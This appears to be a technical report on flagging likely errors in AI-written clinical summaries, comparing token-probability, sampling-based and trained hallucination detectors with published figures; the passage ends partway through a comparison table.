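# Uncertainty highlighting in AI-generated clinical summaries: can flags tell clinicians what to check?

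## What is uncertainty highlighting, and why use it on clinical summaries?

Uncertainty highlighting visibly marks, or flags, the parts of an AI-written text that are most likely to be wrong. The system scores each word, phrase or sentence and flags those that score badly. In a clinical summary, which condenses a patient's record or a consultation into a short document, flags are meant to show the clinician which statements to check before signing. Unflagged text may still contain errors that the system missed, and much of the doubt about the method concerns how carefully people read that text.

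The summaries come from large language models, programs that have learned from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Software gives the model the patient's notes and an instruction, and the model writes the summary one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the input and on what it has already written. No step in that process compares a finished sentence with the record. Telling the model not to add information does not always prevent additions. Williams, Bains and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-4 the notes of 100 emergency patients and told it to add nothing that the notes did not contain (*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 2025). Reviewers found added material in 42 of the summaries.

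Many clinicians now use the same technology as an "ambient scribe", which records the conversation with the patient, transcribes it and drafts the visit note. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* for its scribe, Dragon Copilot, lists omitted findings and hallucinated details among the product's limitations, and requires the clinician to review and validate all generated content before it enters the medical record. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, told KFF Health News that invented details are "quite rare" and that physicians review the notes because the technology is imperfect. But in the same article, the physician Robert Wachter said that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time."

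Careful review is also slow. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts labelled everything in 100 generated summaries that the source text did not support. It took each of them 20 hours, or 12 minutes a summary, even though the summaries covered only 20 patients. In an experiment by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, clinicians without any aid spent 11.4 minutes per document looking for missing content and editing the draft. Both research tasks were more thorough than a busy ward would allow, but they give an idea of how long full checking takes. The physician Rebecca Andrews, in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, complained that reviewing the note now takes up the time that the scribe saved. The drafts are also longer than the notes clinicians write themselves, as epocrates,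 a clinical reference service, reported in a digest of a 2026 review, and this adds to the reading. Flags are meant to give clinicians most of the benefit of checking for a fraction of the reading.

### Unsupported statements, distortions and omissions

An unsupported statement, which most papers call a hallucination, is one that the patient's record does not back up. In one emergency patient's summary, GPT-4 listed follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that nobody had arranged. A distortion misstates something that is in the record. Williams and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the correct value appears in the source. For example, a summary distorts the record if it reports a positive result on a bedside test for dizziness that the note records as negative. Distortions often involve drugs. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for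 Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters found several cases where a doctor had mentioned considering a medication, or having it ready, and the model recorded it as given.

For flagging purposes these two are alike, because both leave a sentence in the summary that doesn't match the record. An omission is different because the model leaves out something important, so no word in the summary is wrong and there is nothing to flag. GPT-4, for example, omitted an eye pressure measurement from one summary and the activation of the hospital's stroke protocol from another.

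The best a system can do about omissions is mark the source record. Bedi and colleagues put red flags on doubtful sentences in the summary and blue flags on sentences in the original record that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. The blue flags gave clinicians much more to read. To catch about nine in ten omissions, the system had to mark 26% of the source sentences for radiology reports, 29% for visit transcripts, and between 62% and 72% for long hospital records and biomedical articles. Flagging two thirds of a record saves a clinician little reading.

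Whether a statement is "unsupported" also depends on what counts as the record. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, experts found 114 unsupported items in 100 generated summaries and 286 in 100 summaries written by doctors. Presumably the doctors' count was higher because they knew things about their patients that were not in the section of the notes used for comparison. So a flag means that the system could not find backing for a statement, which may still be true.

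### How often models make these errors

The most quoted figures are out of date, because they come from a 2025 paper in which Williams and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They found distortions in 10% of summaries, unsupported statements in 42% and omissions in 47%. Only a third of the summaries had no errors, compared with a tenth of those by the older GPT-3.5. These figures need some care, because the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of the 48 unsupported items in their breakdown were the model filling in those gaps. Most errors were minor, with a mean potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. In the worst case, a summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

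Error rates per sentence look much lower. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from 18 set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they found 1.47% of sentences hallucinated and 3.45% omitted, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Part of the gap with GPT-4's 42% comes from the unit of counting. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, a 20-sentence note contains at least one hallucination about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26).

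Later measurements fall in between, and they vary with the model and the type of document. Bedi and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, summarize five kinds of medical text, and the share of unsupported sentences ranged from 4.4% for visit notes to 8.5% for discharge summaries. GPT-5 labelled the sentences, and on 46 documents it agreed with two clinicians about which ones contained an error about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Small models did worse in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, where four of them, fine-tuned to summarize reports of clot removal from brain arteries, had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Almost half of those errors put the vessel on the wrong side of the body. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarize data that patients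 had entered in a cancer-care app, and another AI model gave 23 of the 103 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues work for the company that makes the app.

Blinded clinicians rated a tool built into a Dutch hospital's record system more favourably. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of AI and physician summaries in April 2025. They rated the AI summaries about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%, and 3.1% of the AI summaries were rejected.

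A summary's measured hallucination rate may depend as much on how strictly the judge checking it reads as on which model wrote it. Suppose a doctor and patient talk about continuing metformin and monitoring blood sugar, and the note mentions diabetes, a word neither of them used. Some judges count that as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested notes from 100 consultations and found a hallucination rate of 35.2% when an AI judge accepted only literal support. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge could allow reasonable clinical inferences, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. A flagging system that applies the same literal standard would therefore put most of its flags on statements that clinicians consider fine.

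None of these figures comes from clinicians checking a 2026 frontier model against patient records. The closest study is *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), which looked at summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of six dimensions, the summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 on a scale where 3 is fully faithful, but a single annotator scored only 51 pairs. The best current models probably make fewer errors than the older ones, but it is hard to say how many fewer.

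Rare errors are hard to spot. In Bedi and colleagues' data, a visit note has about 27 sentences. On average, about one is unsupported, and it reads as fluently as the rest.

### Score, threshold, mark

The design itself has three steps:

1. **Score each piece of text.** The piece can be a word, a sentence or a claim, which is the smallest part of a summary that someone can check as true or false on its own. The score can come from the model's own word probabilities, from sampling the model repeatedly to see whether its answers agree, or from a separate checker that compares the text with the record.
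2. **Compare the score with a threshold.** This is a cut-off that the developer fixes in advance.
3. **Mark what fails.** The text stays as the model wrote it, with a flag added.

In the system that Bedi and colleagues built, a second model, GPT-5-mini, rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). If a sentence is rated supported three times, partly supported once and unsupported once, its average is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. That sentence gets a red flag if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6.

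*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* suggests that a system could either flag or suppress statements that score below the threshold. Suppression saves the clinician time, but it also removes true statements that scored badly, without the reader knowing. Flagging lets the clinician decide whether to keep each statement.

Three numbers describe how well the flags work. For example, in a summary of 40 statements, 4 of which are wrong, the system might flag 6 statements, 3 of which are errors.

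- **Flag recall** is the share of all errors that receive a flag: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- **Flag precision** is the share of flags that fall on real errors: 3 of 6, or 50%. Flags scattered at random would manage 10%, since 4 statements in 40 are wrong.
- **Flag density** is the share of the text that carries a flag: 6 of 40, or 15%. It can also be given as a number of flags per document.

The fourth error is among the 34 unflagged statements, so a clinician who checks only the flagged ones will sign off on it. A stricter threshold might flag 12 statements and catch all 4 errors. That would raise recall to 100%, but precision would drop to 33% and density would double to 30%. With a given score, raising recall usually lowers precision, and improving both requires a better score.

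The system flagged 8–24% of summary sentences across the five kinds of text that Bedi and colleagues tested, and it caught 83–95% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. In summaries of hospital stays, 6.1% of sentences were unsupported. The system caught 85.7% of these while flagging 13.5% of all sentences, so roughly 39 of every 100 flags marked an unsupported sentence. For radiology reports, the figure was about 22. Clinicians would check a supported sentence more often than an unsupported one, but this may be tolerable because these two kinds of summary had only one to two flags per document.

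### Do any products show such flags?

Documents from four companies that sell clinical scribes or summary tools (Abridge, Microsoft, Commure and EverHealth) describe no product that flags the doubtful statements in a finished summary, though some describe components that could be used to build one.

Abridge scores the claims in its draft notes, but uses the scores to correct the draft instead of highlighting text for the clinician. According to Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, published in August 2025, one model checks each claim in the first draft against the conversation. For each claim the model flags, an automated system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the alarm before the clinician sees the note. In the company's example, a patient says Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro, and the system fixes the note. Abridge reports that its detector catches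 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, but no one outside the company helped produce that figure. Most errors left in the final draft are ones that the detector missed or the correction step failed to fix, so showing the same detector's verdicts to clinicians would do little about them. It might help more with what Abridge calls questionable inference, meaning plausible claims that most clinicians would not feel confident making. Clinicians have to decide which passages of a note to check. Selecting a passage shows the part of the transcript it came from, as Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains.

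Microsoft's *The review workflow* describes how Dragon Copilot puts a blue background on every AI-generated section until the clinician edits it. The background marks where the text came from, and because it covers nearly all the text, it cannot direct anyone's attention. The new note-review prompts that Microsoft announced in March 2026, in *Unify. Simplify. Scale*, concern how specific the diagnosis codes are.

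The nearest thing to selective flags is a tool for developers that finds contradictions within a document. Microsoft's *Introducing Clinical Conflict Detection Safeguards in Healthcare Agent Service* announces a private preview of it for applicants. If a report says that the patient's gallbladder was removed six weeks ago but also that a scan shows new densities in the gallbladder, the software returns the position of both passages and a confidence score. Microsoft suggests that an application could highlight these for the clinician before sign-off. Because the software mainly compares a document with itself, it would miss an invented detail that contradicts nothing else in the note.

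Commure has a "Confidence Layer" on its product roadmap, but the items under it are a console for monitoring usage and a link to medical reference content. The help pages for OfficeEMR, the record system EverHealth Scribe works in, list what clinicians should check with special attention: medications and doses, numbers and lab values, left versus right, and negations such as "denies" versus "has". This advice is sensible, but it is the same for every note, whether or not the model had trouble with it.

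Four companies are a small part of this market. Epic and Oracle, which make the big record systems, or other scribe companies such as Nabla and Suki may have a similar feature.

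## Do the model's own word probabilities point to its errors?

The uncertainty score that takes the least computation comes from the language model that wrote the summary. Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software can save these probabilities and flag words the model gave a low probability, without running a second model or generating more text. However, most such scores have distinguished summaries with errors from those without only slightly better than chance.

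### Probability, surprisal and entropy

Software usually stores a token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability p. The log-probability is 0 when p is 1 and becomes more negative as p falls. Removing the minus sign gives the token's surprisal, −ln p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.61 when p is 0.01.

Surprisal concerns only the token that the model wrote. Entropy describes how widely the model spread its probability over all the candidates for that position:

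H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for which the entropy is about 0.90. If one candidate had all the probability, the entropy would be 0. The two measures can differ. Models often pick tokens partly at random, and if the model picked the third candidate, the surprisal would be 2.30 but the entropy would still be 0.90.

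### From fragments to words and sentences

Clinicians read words, but the model writes fragments, and a long drug name may take four or five of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes a drug name in three fragments with probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99. The first fragment settles which drug it will be and the other two finish the spelling. The usual ways of combining the three numbers give very different results:

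| Rule | Calculation | Score for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of the product | 0.66 |
| Ordinary mean | (0.30 + 0.95 + 0.99) ÷ 3 | 0.75 |

If the system flags everything below 0.5, the product and the minimum put a flag on the name and the two means do not.

In a case from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a model made the wrong diagnosis "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it wrote in five tokens. Only the first token, "Ant", was really in doubt, because the rest of the term was easy to predict from it. The five probabilities averaged 0.754, so the wrong diagnosis looked fairly safe. Medical vocabulary is full of long terms like this. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) also separates the first token of a hallucinated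 passage from the later ones, on the idea that hallucinations are easier to detect at some positions than at others.

Scoring whole sentences raises the same problem. The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token, so thirty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.21, although none of them is doubtful. Perplexity corrects for length. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) defines it as the average surprisal per token and *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) as e raised to the power of that average, and both definitions rank sentences in the same order. But averaging can hide a one-word error, such as a wrong dose, among twenty unremarkable words. Using the lowest probability or highest entropy in the sentence avoids this, though it makes longer sentences more likely to be flagged simply because they have more words.

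For phrases, a system also has to decide where each one begins and ends. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of finding the separate claims in a model's answer. Grouping tokens by a threshold on their scores matched the reference claims poorly (F1 of 0.39, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect). Cutting the text into 20-token windows reached 0.65, and a detector trained for the job reached 0.91.

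Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built word highlights of this kind for answers that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave to medical questions. They dropped punctuation, averaged the log-probabilities of each word's fragments, and displayed 1 − exp(average) as the word's uncertainty. This is one minus the geometric mean of the fragments' probabilities, so the invented drug name above would show 0.34. The interface put a red background behind each word, darker for higher uncertainty, and readers could move a threshold to hide the paler highlights.

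### Why a harmless verb can outrank a wrong dose

Take another invented example, an instruction in a discharge summary: "Continue furosemide 40 mg daily". The patient's record says 20 mg, so the dose is wrong. Suppose that the model gave these probabilities at the two positions:

| Position | Word written | Other candidates | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Continue", 0.40 | "Take" 0.30, "Give" 0.20, "Maintain" 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
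| Dose | "40", 0.55 | "20" 0.40, "80" 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The harmless verb has a higher surprisal than the dose, so any threshold low enough to flag the dose also flags the verb and every other word in the summary with a surprisal above 0.60. The gap between the verb and the dose is wider when measured by entropy.

All four verbs give an acceptable instruction and their probabilities add up to 1, so the uncertainty is only about wording. The doses mean different things, and the correct one had a probability of 40%. To rank the verb and the dose correctly, a score would have to add together the probabilities of wordings that mean the same. Semantic entropy, a method that samples the model repeatedly, is based on this idea.

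*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about computer code. A model that names a new variable has many reasonable names to choose from, so whichever it writes gets a low probability, and a programmer may mistake the flag for a warning about a bug. In the paper's experiment, highlighting low-probability tokens gave programmers no benefit over plain text. Prose has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The word "physicist" gets a middling score because other words could have stood there, but the error is the year, which should be 1903.

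Besides free wording, summaries pose a second problem because good ones also copy a lot from their source. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer from a supplied document and found two internal mechanisms with opposite effects on entropy. Parts of the network called induction heads find an earlier passage that matches the current one and copy what came next. Disabling these heads raised entropy, so copying normally makes the model's distribution sharper. But the same heads also seem to activate "entropy neurons", which flatten the distribution again. A word that the model copied correctly from the record can therefore still have high entropy and be falsely flagged.

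### Tests on summaries

The usual measure in these tests is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item with an error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen item without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Kuleshova and colleagues tested news summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked the hallucinations. The highest token entropy in a summary gave an AUROC of 0.61 for Mistral-7B, 0.60 for Llama-2-7B and 0.54 for Llama-2-13B. Perplexity scored between 0.48 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. The results varied by several hundredths between runs, so the differences among the models mean little. The same entropy score was somewhat higher, at 0.62 to 0.67, when the models answered questions from a document. Adjusting entropy for how actively the induction heads were copying raised the AUROC for Mistral's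 summaries to 0.69, but it reached only 0.60 for the two Llama models.

These models date from 2023, but newer ones give similar results. *TPA* (2025) reports a perplexity AUROC of 0.62 on RAGTruth for Llama-3-8B, and 0.70 for an entropy score normalized for length, the best result for a simple score in this group. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports 0.63 for perplexity after running RAGTruth's texts through Llama-3.1-8B. Entropy over the 20 most likely candidates scored only 0.37, which means that texts with hallucinations tended to have lower entropy than sound ones. Small changes in how entropy is calculated can evidently make a weak signal misleading.

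Shapiro and colleagues also set one threshold for each score and applied it across ten kinds of task. On summarization, perplexity and top-20 entropy both had an F1 of 24.5 out of 100, averaged over the two classes. The identical F1 values suggest that, at these thresholds, both scores put nearly every summary in the same class. A threshold that works for chat answers may be useless for summaries.

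All of these scores apply to a whole text, but a flag has to mark a particular statement. Zhang and colleagues averaged token entropy over each claim in general-knowledge answers and biographies written by five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They labelled each claim based on whether 20 further answers by the same model contradicted it, and entropy predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.60. People also judged 2,000 claims from one of the models, Qwen3-14B, and found 18.6% of them wrong. Setting aside the fifth of these claims with the highest entropy lowered the error rate only to 15.2%.

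Flags would have marked 20% of the claims, with a calculated recall of about 35% and precision of about 32%. Random flags would have had a recall of 20% and a precision of 19%. The signal is therefore better than chance, but the flags would have missed about two in three errors.

Errors in clinical summaries are much rarer than one in five, which greatly lowers precision. If token entropy had the same detection and false-alarm rates as in Zhang and colleagues' test, a visit note with roughly one unsupported sentence in 27 would get between four and five flags, and only about one flag in eleven would mark an unsupported sentence. This is a rough projection from a different kind of text. Still, Bedi and colleagues caught 87.5% of the unsupported sentences in the visit notes with 3.7 flags per note, using their second model's ratings. They also compared several alternative scorers, but none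 used the probabilities of the model that wrote the summary.

### Tests on medical questions

Ren and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 parts of a patient's case, from a single sentence up to the whole record, and asked for a diagnosis. On 181 cases adapted from medical licensing examinations, entropy separated right from wrong diagnoses fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.766. On 171 synthetic consultations from DDXPlus, it did no better than chance (0.501). Average token probability did well on DDXPlus, so the model's output contained some signal, but a developer could not have known in advance which measure would detect it.

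*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports results from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on two sets of biomedical questions, BioASQ and MedicalQA. The score was the total surprisal of the answer. AUROC was 0.656 on BioASQ and 0.690 on MedicalQA. Average precision was 0.63 and 0.85, but random flags would have had a precision of about 0.52 and 0.78, because the model answered 52% of the BioASQ questions and 78% of the MedicalQA questions incorrectly.

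*The First Token Knows* (2026) reports a much better result. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions from memory, 1,000 from each of two datasets. Confidence at the answer's first token alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.820, slightly above the 0.793 of a score that compares the meaning of several sampled answers. The first-token score needs only one answer.

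This fits the explanation from the furosemide example. A short answer, such as a person's name, leaves little room for rewording, and its first token usually determines the answer. Summaries also have positions like this, such as doses, lab values, drug names, "left" or "right", and "denies" or "reports". A system that scored only the token that determines the choice at each of those positions would avoid flagging harmless verbs. It might do considerably better than the averages above, but the comparison is imperfect because the models in *The First Token Knows* had no document to consult. A summarizing model has the record and may make errors for other reasons, such as copying a value from the wrong visit.

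### Trained detectors

Much of the recent work has replaced fixed formulas with small models that learn to recognize errors. HALT, a detector built by Shapiro and colleagues, has only about 5 million parameters. Its input is the sequence of log-probabilities for the 20 most likely candidates at each position, not the words themselves. On summarization, its F1 was 66.9 in the version for Llama 3.1 and 70.8 in the version for Qwen 2.5, compared with 24.5 for perplexity. Most of the improvement came from using the scores in order. Ordinary classifiers given only summary statistics of the same log-probabilities reached an F1 of 43 at best across all tasks, compared with 67 for HALT.

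However, HALT assesses each text as a whole and leaves finding the exact passage to future work. It could help clinicians decide which summaries to read first by flagging those that probably contain an error, but it wouldn't show them where to look. On the RAGTruth texts, a detector that reads the words and was trained on the same collection had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.71 for HALT.

Two other detectors work at the level of the word or claim. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes TokenHD-8B, which scores every token and had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on four benchmarks. Those figures come only from responses that contained an error, so they measure how well it locates errors in faulty text but not how often it would flag a sound summary. Zhang and colleagues' detector reads internal activations while the model is writing. Setting aside the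 fifth of human-judged claims it rated most doubtful cut the error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%, which works out to a flag recall of 55% and a precision of 51%. That is much better than token entropy, but the detector requires running the model on one's own machines, since commercial services do not normally provide activations.

### Getting the probabilities, and trusting them

Shapiro and colleagues write that most services offering developers access to language models can return the log-probabilities of up to about 20 candidates per token. Across 12 models, the top 20 candidates held between 95% and 99.7% of the total probability, so entropy calculated from them is close to the full entropy. Villavicencio and colleagues got their scores from gpt-4o-mini this way. Ren and colleagues ran their token-based methods only on Llama-3.1, whose weights are public. They didn't use these methods on GPT-4.1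 because they classed them as needing access to the model's internals. Support can differ between models from the same provider, so a developer has to check it for the exact model in use. A hospital that buys a finished scribe depends on the vendor to provide the log-probabilities.

One way round this is to feed the finished summary and its source into an open model and record the probability it gives each token, as Shapiro and colleagues did for their main tests. This also works for summaries that a person or another program edited after the first draft, when the original probabilities no longer match the text. But the open model's probabilities reflect what it would have written itself, and wording that is natural for one model can be unusual for another.

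When Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector trained on Llama's probabilities to Qwen's, its F1 across all tasks fell from 67 to 54. A simple threshold is unlikely to carry over any better, so someone has to reset it each time a vendor replaces the model behind its product.

Part of the difference between models comes from instruction training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Instruction training does not in itself reward accurate probabilities, so it can make a model less calibrated. Poor calibration affects thresholds more than ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the instruction-tuned models in *The First Token Knows* still ranked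 their answers well. But a rule such as "flag everything below 0.5" may produce ten flags per summary with one model and none with another.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty. They write out long working before the summary, and this working becomes part of the context for every later token. In the furosemide example, the model might choose between 40 mg and 20 mg in its working, giving "40" a probability of 0.55. Because the working then contains "40 mg", the model may repeat the number in the summary with a probability of 0.99. The surprisal of the wrong dose in the text that the clinician sees would drop from 0.60 to 0.01.

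The model's uncertainty about the dose still shows in the word probabilities of its reasoning, so a system could look for it where the dose first appears. The provider would have to return the reasoning along with its probabilities, and the system would have to match each statement in the summary to the point in the reasoning where the model arrived at it. The tests described above did not measure how much of the signal remains in clinical summaries written by reasoning models.

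## Does sampling the model several times reveal unreliable claims?

A language model that summarizes the same record twice will usually word the summary differently, and sometimes it will also change a fact. Sampling methods look for these changes by running the model several more times on the same record and flagging claims in the first summary that the other versions contradict or omit. They require only the model's text output, so they also work with services that do not return token probabilities. They should also help with reasoning models, because each run works out details such as the furosemide dose from scratch.

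### From a summary to a score

The method has four steps:

1. **Split the summary into claims.** "Discharged on furosemide 40 mg daily, blood test in one week" contains two, the dose and the test.
2. **Generate more versions.** The software runs the model again at a higher temperature, a setting that makes it pick less likely tokens more often. Each run produces either a whole new summary or an answer to a question about one claim.
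3. **Group the versions by meaning.** "Continue furosemide 40 mg daily" and "Take 40 mg of furosemide every day" belong together, and "furosemide 20 mg daily" belongs in another group.
4. **Score the disagreement.** The more the versions differ in meaning, the more doubtful the claim.

Grouping samples by meaning keeps a harmless choice of verb from being mistaken for uncertainty about the claim, as can happen with token probabilities. Two texts are usually grouped together if a second model judges that each implies the other. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" implies that Paris is the capital of France when it answers "What is the capital of France?" but not on its own.

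Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over every group c, and P(c) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group. If the software has token probabilities, it can estimate P(c) by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise it uses the share of samples in each group, and the resulting measure is called discrete semantic entropy.

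Suppose ten samples give the furosemide dose as 40 mg six times, 20 mg three times and 80 mg once. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if they gave ten different doses.

The score is calculated from all the model's answers together, so it is 0.90 whether the summary has 40, 20 or 80 mg. A clinician can see from it that the dose is doubtful, but not which dose is right. The most common answer here, 40 mg, is wrong, since the record has 20 mg. Some methods instead count how many samples disagree with the summary. On that count, 40 mg scores 4 out of 10 and 80 mg scores 9 out of 10.

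### Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT

Semantic entropy became widely known through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). They used it to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random seed would have produced something else. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

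The tests covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. With ten sampled answers per question, entropy calculated after grouping the answers by meaning predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording alone. The grouping can go wrong, as in one example where the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and reported uncertainty about the date, although the model's answers were consistent.

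For summaries, the more important limitation is that Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages containing the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. A model that summarizes a record always has its source, but these results show only that sampling can detect gaps in what a model remembers, not how well it detects misreadings of a document.

A year earlier, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied the same idea to longer text. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and human annotators labelled each of the 1,908 sentences. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions of each passage. In the most accurate variant, a language model read each version and answered whether it supported the original sentence. Each sentence's score was the share of "no" answers.

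SelfCheckGPT's average precision for finding wrong sentences was 93 out of 100, against 88 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Random flags would have reached 73, because 73% of the sentences were wrong. Manakul and colleagues also tested the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences after removing the passages that were invented from start to finish. Here random flags had an average precision of 30, token probabilities 39 and SelfCheckGPT 53. Clinical summaries are more like this second task because most of their content is sound, but their errors are far rarer.

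In another experiment, which matters more for clinical use, they replaced the 20 versions with a single reference text, the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, and average precision on the harder task rose from 53 to 65. A clinical summary always has a reference text, the patient's record. If software can compare a claim with the record directly, that may be simpler and give stronger evidence than generating 20 more summaries.

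### Tests on radiology reports

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) tested sampling on chest X-ray reports written by two AI models, MedVersa and RaDialog. Each model wrote one report per X-ray at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the first report. The system flagged a sentence if fewer than six reports supported it for MedVersa, or fewer than four for RaDialog. These cut-offs were chosen on 300 X-rays so that few correct sentences would be flagged. The test used another 208 X-rays and counted a sentence as false if GPT-4 found that the radiologist's own report did not fully support it.

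| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that were false | 37% | 48% |
| Flag density | 14% | 16% |
| Flag precision | 73% | 71% |
| Flag recall | 28% | 24% |

Precision was well above the 37% and 48% that random flags would have reached, but about three in four false sentences had no flag, partly because Zhang, Sambara and colleagues set the cut-off to favour precision. They also tried scores based on token entropy, but these did not identify the false reports.

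In this experiment, GPT-4 both scored the sentences and decided which were false, so mistakes common to both steps could make the results look better than they are. Its judgements matched those of clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences.

Flags were much more reliable for some findings than others. For MedVersa, 54 of the 63 flags on sentences about tubes, lines and other devices fell on false statements, compared with 9 of 16 on sentences about the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Reports with more flags also tended to contain more false sentences. MedVersa's reports with at least two flags averaged 4.2 false sentences, compared with 1.9 for those with fewer. For RaDialog the difference was smaller, 3.6 compared with 2.7.

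As a rough projection like the one for token entropy, MedVersa's detection rate and 6% false-alarm rate would produce about two flags per visit note, and only about 15% of flags would mark an unsupported sentence.

RadFlag also treats small differences as agreement. In one case, the first report correctly placed the tip of a breathing tube 2.5 inches from the point where the windpipe divides, and one of the extra versions placed it at 3.5 inches. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues counted this as support because models make more small errors at high temperatures. That is sensible for X-ray reports, but the same rule could count "furosemide 20 mg" as support for "furosemide 40 mg". A system for discharge summaries would need to compare numbers strictly while allowing differences in wording.

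*Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) scores a whole radiology report by how much it differs from resampled ones, using a metric that counts clinical errors between two reports. It also scores each sentence, since an overall score can hide one doubtful finding among several safe ones. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied the count-based version of semantic entropy to models that interpret radiology images.

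### When another version leaves the claim out

Sampling works best on a question with one answer. A summary contains dozens of claims, and another version may omit some of them because it includes different details. If a claim about mild knee arthritis appears in the first summary but in only three of ten others, the model may be highly confident in the claim and often omit it as a minor detail. But an invented claim can show the same pattern. For example, the rheumatology and neurology appointments that GPT-4 invented might be missing from every other version, with nothing to contradict them.

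Researchers have handled missing claims in three ways. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate variant counts a version that does not mention a claim as failing to support it. Zhang and colleagues, whose SpanUQ detector came up in the discussion of token entropy, leave such versions out of the count. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which tested claims against 25 resamples, the versions that support, contradict and do not mention the claim form three groups, and the score is the entropy over them. The table applies each rule to three invented examples with ten extra versions:

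| Claim in the summary | Support / contradict / do not mention | Missing counts against | Missing left out | Entropy of three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide 40 mg (wrong dose) | 6 / 4 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
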